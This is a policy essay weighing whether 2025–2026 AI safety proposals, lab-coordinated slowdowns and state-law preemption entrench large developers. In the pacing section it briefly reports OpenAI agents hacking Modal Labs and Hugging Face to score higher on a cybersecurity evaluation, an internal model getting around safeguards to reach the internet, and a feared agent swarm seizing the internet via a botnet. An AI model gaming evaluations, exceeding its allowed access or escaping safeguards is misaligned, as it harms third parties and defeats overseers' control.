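Amodei is mostly right about cost. A ten-person startup doesn't spend $1 billion a year on research, so Anthropic's framework would not cover it unless it earned $500 million a year and trained a very large model. For a company just over Anthropic's spending threshold, a hypothetical $10 million annual evaluation bill would be 1 per cent of its research budget. For one just inside the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which requires at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, it would be about 0.3 per cent of that spending. Neither share is large enough to determine which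 companies compete at the frontier.

Khan has a better version of the objection. A growing company would have to go through evaluations and audits as it enters the top group, and OpenAI hasn't said where the cutoff would be or who would pay.

The FRONTIER Act does define its threshold, but it gives newcomers less time to prepare. Today's very large developers would have a year from the day the government licensed the first available evaluator, while a company that entered the top tier after that would have 90 days. The newcomer could anticipate crossing the threshold and start early, but it would still have to find an evaluator and provide access to its records in about a quarter of the time. Giving every newcomer a year would reduce safety only slightly, since the company would already have an audited safety framework from the tier below.

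Amodei overstates his case in two places. He said California's SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, but a smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish a transparency report. Anthropic's own framework also gives all covered developers the same duties, so a company a year behind the leader would do much the same work. The FRONTIER Act fits his description better because its duties increase with size. However, it measures size in money, so a rich company with a mediocre model would have heavier duties than a frugal one with the best model.

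The two plans also treat falling computing costs differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but never lower them, which would protect challengers as large training runs became cheaper. But the department then couldn't cover a small developer whose model turned out to be dangerous, the problem Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic's plan would have an agency review the criteria every year and might eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability. That would be safer, but challengers would be less certain when the rules might apply to them.

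### Open weights near the frontier

Miller also argues that blocking powers would suppress open models and force small businesses to buy access from companies like Anthropic. The drafts support this argument much more strongly.

Anthropic's framework doesn't forbid developers to publish their models' weights. But the agency could act if a model posed a significant catastrophic risk even with its safeguards, and anyone who downloads a model can remove the safeguards. If an evaluator found such a risk after release, a closed developer could add a filter or withdraw the model and then ask the agency to let it release new ones, but an open developer couldn't change the copies people already had. If the agency insisted on correcting the violation first, the open developer might never be allowed to release another covered model, open or closed.

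The lower computing threshold makes this more than a distant possibility. Meta spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI, so Anthropic's framework would cover its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B. That model fell well below SB 1047's threshold and would also fall below the FRONTIER Act's. Coverage alone wouldn't have stopped Meta from publishing it, since an evaluator might have found no serious danger. But Meta would have had to consider what might happen if an evaluator found one later.

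The FRONTIER Act is easier on open developers. It treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new public report, but it sets no special test for the release. A very large developer's evaluator could recommend against a release. The developer would have to respond, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to follow the advice.

Emergency orders could still worry businesses that use open models. An order against a model would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on its output, unless the secretary decided otherwise. It would bind the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. A startup running its own downloaded copy seems to fall outside that group, but with penalties of up to $10 million a day, a cautious startup or cloud company might stop using the model anyway.

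In his August reply, Amodei argued that open weights do little to spread power, because they mainly help whoever has the most chips. He has a point about the largest models, which are expensive to run. But a small business can rent chips from many suppliers, and it can use a closed model only on the developer's terms. He also said good rules would allow open models and address their particular risks, and he supported testing these models as they approached the frontier. His company's framework doesn't explain how a developer that had already published a model's weights could satisfy an agency that objected to the model. Testing before publication would reduce the problem, since the developer could still fix a model that failed.

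### Who should do the testing

In the same exchange, Amodei argued more broadly that his critics underrate how far fair institutions can disperse power. He compared such institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does. On this view, a small developer should want formal rules, because without them officials will deal mostly with the companies they know. The events of June and August support this argument, since informal dealings gave the largest companies access that small developers lacked.

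However, courts are a good comparison only if the institution is independent. The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency power to the secretary of commerce, the official who issued the June order. The secretary would also appoint the under secretary who would license evaluators and write the detailed rules. The bill doesn't include Anthropic's requirement that officials treat equally capable models equally, although a court could overturn an arbitrary final order.

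There are three main ideas about who should examine the models, and each of them is open to capture.

Khan thinks Congress should seriously consider having government employees do the assessments. Private assessors are useful when there are too many products for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier labs. A public evaluator would also not depend on those labs for fees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes starting with government assessment and handing work to approved private assessors only if a healthy market for them develops. The government would keep the final say.

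But a public agency would need staff who have worked at frontier labs, because few others have the skills, and some of them would expect to return to the labs. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan has no conflict-of-interest rules or waiting periods for such staff. The agency would also need the labs' help to design its tests. Khan considers this help the most lasting source of influence in OpenAI's plan, because whoever defines the measure of danger largely decides what the law means. A test built around the incumbents' models might also give misleading results for a challenger's unusual design. It would help if the agency published the methods, had outsiders check them and decided the final version, provided it had enough money to do the work itself. The Great American AI Act would have given the testing center $100 million a year, but the FRONTIER Act provides no funding for its new office.

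The FRONTIER Act would rely on private evaluators licensed by the government. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into the law because evaluators can change their methods as models change. Applicants for a licence would propose their own methods, and the department would set minimum requirements after public notice and comment. A challenger could therefore object to the requirements before they took effect, which the White House framework does not allow.

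Developers choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Bullock fears that under Illinois's audit law, where the developer pays the auditor, auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and that only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit will restrain them. The FRONTIER Act removes most of that restraint by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they engaged in wilful misconduct. In exchange, an evaluator could lose its licence if the models it had verified proved inadequately protected. That might work, but only if an official is willing to revoke the licence. And if there are only five or so very large developers, an evaluator that offends one of them loses about a fifth of its possible customers.

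Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't require, deals with the problem most directly because developers who can't choose their evaluator can't drop one for being strict.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an idea Amodei supports. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A similar body for AI could pay salaries that attract experts and could update its rules faster than Congress can.

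FINRA oversees thousands of firms with different interests, while frontier AI has about five leading developers. If those developers paid for a similar body and chose most of its board, they could write rules for the companies trying to catch up with them. FINRA reserves some board seats for small firms and for people from outside the industry. An AI version would need at least those protections, plus seats for open-weight developers, and a public agency would have to approve its rules before they became binding.

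## Coordinated slowing: the 2026 calls to pace the frontier

The federal bills would mostly leave a developer free to build its next model as fast as it can. In the second half of 2026, employees of the leading labs, and then their chief executives, asked for development itself to slow down. This gave critics a new version of the charge that calls for safety rules entrench the largest developers, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to do less.

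### From a letter to a speed limit

OpenAI had to pause its model training because of the break-out it disclosed on 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its agents had hacked Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman later said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared for what the models could do.

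A week later, employees of several labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counts 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models. They included Amodei and employees of smaller labs, such as Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

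The signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz supports the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because he thinks that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do it "via much worse mechanisms". Someone who worries about haste could agree. The June export order was an improvised mechanism of this kind.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), giving two reasons to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

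He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he believed an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately and wanted governments to require it of other labs. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

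Parekh's newsletter post on the November sequel, *AI* (2026), reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that fast development requires, disagreed. Three days later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines the law that Sacks called regulatory capture. Its most unusual proposal would make a company at the frontier wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. This wait would restrict the lab's research but not its sales, whereas the White House review delays a model's release and may leave the lab free to use it internally.

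Anthropic began with a 14-day version of its own, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It also postponed training its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. On the day of Amodei's sequel, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

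Amodei said government could slow the labs by limiting the computing power they use for research or by blocking the training and release of models whose safeguards had not kept up. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he was open to both but preferred the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Limiting computing power would probably be better for challengers, because a fixed cap would restrain OpenAI long before it restrained a much smaller spender such as MiniMax. Blocking models requires an official to decide whose safeguards are good enough.

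### Why the labs can't simply agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether the companies had a good reason. They judge less suspicious arrangements, such as joint research, by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Executives can go to prison for the clearest violations, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

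If four labs agreed not to release a better model before June, their customers would wait longer for improvements, and each lab could spend less on keeping up with the others. A court might well see the agreement as a limit on output. If the labs agreed only to share a test for biological weapons risks, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and might find little harm.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would produce unsafe buildings. The Court replied, in effect, that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous has to persuade Congress. Earlier, in 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers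 settled without admitting the charge.

Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic was then discussing. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

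Only Congress can exempt companies from antitrust law. Regulators can say they don't intend to sue, but customers can still sue. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's line about the waiver and Altman's reply.

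Their case looks difficult on the public facts. Praising a competitor's essay is not a promise to that competitor, and the delays came at different times for different stated reasons. OpenAI stopped after a security failure in September, and Anthropic stopped in November, saying no incident had prompted it. But Anthropic hoped its example would push other labs to call for a larger halt, and courts can treat public signals between competitors as evidence of a deal.

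Antitrust law already allows each lab to slow down alone. The labs can also lobby jointly for a law that slows all of them, because courts protect petitions to government even when the result would reduce competition. If Congress imposed a waiting period, a lab that obeyed it wouldn't be conspiring with anyone. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

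Lawfare describes ways to address the remaining uncertainty without a broad antitrust exemption. Congress could create safe harbours for safety work or copy the exemption that already covers sharing information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The request is the part of the pacing campaign that best fits the charge of entrenchment. Under a broad exemption, a few incumbents could meet privately and decide how fast the industry moves, without the usual court review of their agreement. A challenger harmed by the decision would lose its best legal remedy.

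The labs answer that Congress may take years to set a limit and they might need one within months. That could justify a temporary exemption for a specific delay, but not a broad exemption. Officials would have to attend the discussions, the terms would have to be published, and the labs would be barred from discussing prices or customers.

### What a 90-day wait does to a six-month lead

Who gains from a waiting period depends on who has to wait. In a hypothetical example, a leader finishes model A on day 0, and a challenger finishes an equally good model on day 180. Each company then needs 180 days of work to build a better model, B, using the model it has just finished. The rule bars a company it covers from doing any of that work for the first 90 days after finishing its earlier model.

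| Rule (all numbers invented) | Leader finishes B | Challenger finishes B | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Day 180 | Day 360 | 180 days |
| Only the leader waits | Day 270 | Day 360 | 90 days |
| Every company waits once it reaches A's level | Day 270 | Day 450 | 180 days |
| Approved firms are exempt, and only the leader is approved | Day 180 | Day 450 | 270 days |

If only the leader waits, it loses half its lead, and a second wait would erase the rest. If approved firms are exempt and the challenger isn't approved, the lead grows by half.

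The leader stays 180 days ahead if everyone waits at the same level, but the challenger still gains something. Without the rule, the leader finishes B on the day the challenger catches up with A, so it always has the better model. With the rule, neither company has anything better than A between day 180 and day 270, so for those 90 days the challenger can offer customers a model as good as the leader's. Each generation now takes nine months instead of six, which makes a six-month lead worth less.

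Amodei's proposal could become either of the middle two rules, depending on how Congress defines the models that must wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to a model that "advances the frontier". A challenger that only matches an existing model hasn't advanced the frontier, so if Congress used those words, the rule might bind only the leader. If Congress instead chose a fixed level of capability, every company would have to wait when it reached that level. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Trent complains that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", but under the first definition it would hinder the leader more than protect it.

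This matters more when competitors are close. The best open-weight models are about four months behind, so a 90-day wait for the leader alone could use up three quarters of its lead over them. Amodei himself observes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The fifth of Amodei's principles, as Parekh lists them, would block models that lack matching gains in safety and security. None of the five exempts approved firms, but the fifth could have a similar effect if officials cleared familiar incumbents faster than newcomers, as they might under licensing. That would be close to the last row of the table. Amodei suggested that a new law could give the decision to the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Published tests and the same deadline for every applicant would remove much of the danger of favoring incumbents.

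The example exaggerates the delay. A real lab would keep working with its older models and human researchers during the wait, so it would lose fewer than 90 days. But the example also leaves out a possible advantage for competitors. If a lab could sell its new model during the wait, a competitor might buy access and use the model for its own research while the developer could not. Congress would have to decide whether the ban applied to everyone using the model or only to the company that made it.

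It also leaves out money. A lab still has to pay its staff and rent its chips during a three-month slowdown, and that might be harder for a challenger that depends on its next round of investment than for Google. This is a reason to bind the leader first, or to shorten the wait for a company that is only catching up.

### Would the industry be policing itself?

Karpf agrees that the race between companies makes AI more dangerous, but his broader objection is that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government requires them and they can impose severe fines. He expects evaluators without that power to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR, the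 evaluator Amodei named, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

This is a fair description of what existed in September. Anthropic had invited its evaluators in, and Parekh reports that in November Amodei still described the company's voluntary steps as experiments. But it describes what Amodei wants less accurately. Even in the September essay, he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other labs. In the November sequel, he asks for mandatory testing, by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both training and release. He also warned in the sequel that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

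Two further positions count against the idea that Amodei wants a comfortable substitute for regulation, since a company seeking legal shelter would have asked for the opposite. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, unlike OpenAI's June plan and the FRONTIER Act. He also wrote that a company that complies with every AI rule should still be liable for harm it causes by carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

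Karpf's complaint that Anthropic is imposing its existing practices on everyone doesn't fit the waiting period, because the legal wait would be four to six times as long as Anthropic's current voluntary one. But the gap can also count against Amodei. If safety requires 60 to 90 days, Anthropic isn't waiting long enough now and won't until its competitors have to.

The best evidence for Karpf's suspicion comes from Amodei's own essays. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This roughly matches the third row of the table, in which everyone slows down and the leader stays ahead. In November he added that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for other labs works better if Anthropic is the leading company. Someone who believes this has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to protect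 Anthropic's lead. It would be very hard for an outsider, or perhaps for Amodei himself, to tell which reason was motivating him.

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes a position similar to Karpf's. He thinks Trump is wrong to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He objects to the labs writing the rules, and Amodei's request for a law doesn't settle who would write them. Congress could adopt the waiting period from Anthropic's outline and still get the definitions, thresholds and tests from people who don't work for the labs.

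Karpf cites Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, to argue that government needn't wait for a new law. The commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a lab that broke a public promise about safety might already be open to FTC action. Enforcing existing rules is a better answer than most proposals to the claim that there's no time, because the agency already exists and its procedures let a company defend itself. It also imposes no new paperwork on challengers.

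The FTC can already act on a practice that is likely to injure consumers, but it would struggle to prove that a danger nobody has yet seen is likely to injure them. It also has no clear authority to order every frontier lab to wait before using a new model. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, so his position is compatible with Khan's. Congress could give the FTC more money to enforce existing law while it debates whether to limit the pace of AI development.

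### Who signed, and who pays

Defenders of the campaign point out that it has support beyond Anthropic. People at competing labs signed the July letter, and rival executives agreed with Amodei in September. This makes it unlikely that the plan serves Anthropic alone, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the plan serves incumbents as a group, since competitors can cooperate for shared gain, as they do in a cartel. Many of the signatories may own shares in the companies they work for.

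The staff of smaller labs are more credible, because a rule that froze the current ranking would hurt their employers. But they signed a request for tools, not for a 90-day wait or an antitrust exemption. When OpenAI endorsed the letter, it said the open-source community should help develop those tools. That would give challengers a say in the tools before anyone used them.

Another reply is that the leaders would bear the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial", a reasonable description where labs are a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

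Shares in Anthropic, which had recently gone public, rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been relieved that Anthropic was taking security seriously, or they may have expected competitors to slow down too, so that the delay would do little harm to its business. A cartel theory would predict such a rise, but so would several innocent explanations, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which is right. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the stock market listing, and Anthropic did go ahead with it.

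Some of the people most worried about AI think the labs are giving up too little. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic announced its delay amid growing criticism from the safety community, which it once counted as its closest ally. Mowshowitz calls even the best current practice "woefully inadequate". These critics want a slower race, and most of them would gain nothing if Anthropic's market share grew.

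### Sacks's question

In September, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, which Bolt (2026) presents as calling their bluff. Sacks told CBS News that making AI safe was the developers' job and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The administration called the request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging".

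He is right that no law forces a lab to hurry, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that a lab can stop for a while. The labs reply that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would prefer that everyone slowed down but whoever slows down alone falls behind. In the example above, a leader loses 90 days of its lead in every generation if it waits alone, and none if everyone waits. A lab can therefore pause voluntarily for a few weeks, as these two have, but if it kept pausing alone, it would eventually lose its lead.

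Sacks's later complaint about fixed costs applies to the audits and evaluators more than to the wait. Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, which leaves out the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect. Comparing models with the current frontier would also avoid the problem that falling computing costs create for fixed thresholds. The cost objection still applies to a challenger just reaching the frontier with much less money than the companies already there.

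The charge of capture is harder to dismiss, because a leading company that sincerely feared its own technology and one that wanted to protect its position would both prefer a wait that applied to every company. They would disagree about a rule that applied only to the leading company. If Amodei wanted to prove his August claim that Anthropic favours rules that help smaller competitors, he could support a law that makes a company wait only when its model is the best in the world.

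## Race arguments against regulation: the campaign to override state AI laws

Opponents of AI rules also say that time is short. They argue that China could overtake the United States while American companies try to comply with the laws of fifty states. They want the federal government to stop states from regulating AI, even if it has not yet written its own rules. Lawyers call this preemption. Since 2025, supporters have sought it from Congress, the president and a federal agency.

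### The case against fifty sets of rules

The campaign grew after January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Matt Perault, who runs AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, told Marketplace (2025) that America was at "a Sputnik moment" and couldn't compete if companies had to follow different laws in different states. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025), he points out that Texas and California did not set policy for the space race.

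He argues that selling a different product in each state is difficult and that conflicting rules take up lawyers' and engineers' time. A large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, while some startups have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers away from the product. If American products then improve more slowly, he says, customers can get their AI from other countries, including China.

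OpenAI made a similar case to the White House in March 2025, in the same submission where it called DeepSeek state-controlled. Lehane (2025), who signed it, counted 781 state AI bills that year and warned that America's lead was narrowing. He added that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. A state law written to apply equally to every developer might therefore burden mainly the American ones.

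In January 2026, more than 40 organisations asked Congress to temporarily override state AI laws. Their letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), warns that a few states could set standards for the whole country, which would weaken democratic accountability. The signatories deny that they want to leave AI unregulated. They want to give Congress time to write a lasting national framework, though they don't say how much. The letter stresses the danger to startups, but no AI company signed it. Its signatories include NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represent some of the largest technology companies.

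The argument is most persuasive about the combined burden of state laws. A legislature that passes one modest law has little reason to consider what the other 49 require, and no state official is responsible for how the country compares with China.

For the largest developers, though, even the combined cost of state rules looks small. If every state imposed a duty as expensive as the highest guess for President Biden's reporting rule, and no state accepted another's paperwork, the total would be only about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's current spending. Delay could do more damage, but none of the three state safety laws requires a developer to wait for a state to approve its model.

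The comparison with China is also weaker than it looks. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Richardson and Tanenblatt, 2026) concedes that Beijing does not regulate lightly, but argues that Chinese companies benefit from having the same rules in every province. That is a good reason for America to have a single national rule, but it doesn't justify going years without any rules.

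Richardson and Tanenblatt, who advise clients on regulation at the law firm Dentons, also try to quantify the harm to startups. PerceptIn, which made autonomous vehicles, budgeted $10,000 for compliance but paid more than $344,000 for each deployment, over twice its research and development costs. It closed in late 2025. But a driverless vehicle must satisfy road-safety authorities whether or not a state has an AI law, so preemption might not have saved the company.

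They also cite a calculation in which tripling a startup's fixed compliance costs turns a 13 per cent profit margin into a 7 per cent loss. That result requires the startup to have already been spending about 10 per cent of its revenue on compliance. Their estimate that compliance adds 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system appears to be the 2021 figure for the EU's AI Act, which is not evidence of what American state laws cost.

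Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), of Andreessen Horowitz, write in *The Evidence Gap* that judges weighing the costs and benefits of state laws almost never have the data to do it well. Members of Congress deciding whether to override those laws have much the same problem.

Some of the campaign's aims also predated the emergency cited to justify them. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it was well known. OpenAI had already cited competition with China when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024. This doesn't make the policies wrong, but it suggests that DeepSeek wasn't the companies' original reason for wanting them.

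### Four attempts at preemption

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Such bills may deal only with spending and revenue, so senators tied the ban to a $42.45 billion broadband programme to get it past that rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025).

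Opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, Inside Privacy reports. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who championed the ban, agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut it to five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the final voting, and Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban altogether. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the deal had failed. Still, the ban had passed the House as part of a very large bill, and it lost when senators voted on it separately.

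The length of the proposed ban on state AI laws was also hard to reconcile with the urgency argument. OpenAI had told the White House that China was determined to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a ban passed in 2025 would have lasted until 2035.

That autumn, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of the order, gives as one reason that differing state laws make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups".

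A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. OpenAI had acknowledged nine months earlier, in a footnote to its submission, that preemption would require an act of Congress.

The administration could still sue, and Colorado changed its law before any court had ruled. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had already postponed the act and Polis had doubted it from the start. They do show that a large company wanted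 the law gone, as well as the startups that campaigners say they are defending.

In March 2026 the White House took the usual route to overriding state laws and sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a different approach, a statement that federal law implicitly overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

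| Attempt | Ordinary step it skipped or would have skipped | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill | A bill of its own, which would usually need 60 votes in the Senate | Removed, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order of December 2025 | A vote in Congress | Lawsuits, but no court ruling on preemption |
| White House recommendations of March 2026 | None | No law |
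| Trade commission statement of July 2026 | A vote in Congress, although the public could comment | Still a proposal |

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the prospects for preemption worsened in November, when Democrats won control of Congress. On 19 November Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for "floor preemption" in place of the bill's original override (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Federal law would then set a minimum, and states could keep more protective laws. Developers might still face several sets of rules, which the campaign set out to prevent.

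### Whose costs would preemption remove?

Counts of state AI bills combine laws that affect very different companies. The California, New York and Illinois safety laws exempt small developers, so overriding them would save a typical startup nothing directly. Laws about particular uses of AI often give small companies less relief. A company that sells a hiring tool may have to meet record-keeping and bias-testing rules in California and pay for an independent audit in New York City. Richardson and Tanenblatt say that in many places a three-person company has the same basic duties as one with a thousand employees. Colorado's original law gave some relief to small businesses that used such tools, but not to the small companies that built them.

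Who would benefit therefore depends on which laws Congress overrides. The ten-year ban would have covered both kinds of law, so it could have saved money for the maker of a hiring tool as well as for OpenAI. The narrower proposals would help small companies much less.

OpenAI asked for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, citing the vetoed SB 1047 as its example. Lehane wrote that preemption would help companies of all sizes, but SB 1047's thresholds were so high that very few startups could have saved anything by escaping it. OpenAI also wanted to limit the protection to companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Lehane proposed a single "front door" for them in Washington, which might have made joining easier for a small company, but the companies with the most to gain from joining were the ones SB 1047 would have covered.

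Andreessen Horowitz's plan also doesn't fully match the argument for it. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that Congress regulate how companies develop models and that states police harmful uses. States could presumably still regulate hiring tools, so much of the patchwork that burdens small firms would remain. Developers of powerful models would have to disclose basic facts, including who built the model, when it came out, what languages it supports and what it is for. California already requires roughly the same of smaller frontier developers. The main California duties that would disappear are the safety frameworks and risk summaries that only the largest developers must publish. Those developers would still have some supervision, because a federal office would test models for national security risks.

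The FRONTIER Act's override is similarly narrow, since it leaves states free to regulate businesses that use AI. But unlike OpenAI's 2025 proposal, it would replace the largest developers' state duties with mandatory federal ones.

The claim that preemption helps startups therefore applies much better to the broad ban, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously, than to the narrower versions that still have supporters in Congress.

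Perault could reply that startups build their products on large models, so a state that slows those models slows the startups too. That objection is fair against a law that can block a release, such as the first version of New York's RAISE Act, but weak against a law that makes a large company publish its safety plans. Startups might also worry that states will lower their thresholds later. Congress could prevent this by setting a national minimum threshold, without overriding state rules on companies above it.

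Preemption by itself also wouldn't do much to entrench the incumbents. If state duties cost them a thousandth of their spending or less, removing those duties can't give them much of an advantage. But these are some of the few AI laws that burden the leaders and spare their smaller competitors, so it is odd to call for their removal in the name of competition.

### Who backed the campaign, and with how much money

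Cruz followed the failed ban with a national AI framework and the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* has 25 entries, including Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several free-market groups. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not on it. Some of the listed organizations, including Americans for Prosperity and NetChoice, also signed the January 2026 letter, though supporting the bill is not the same as supporting the ten-year ban.

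Startups have their own lobby, the American Innovators Network. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the network cites the race with China and promises to mobilise supporters in all 50 states. One of its partners, Andreessen Horowitz, has a stake in many small companies but has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. It can therefore profit from preemption whether the savings go to startups or to incumbents.

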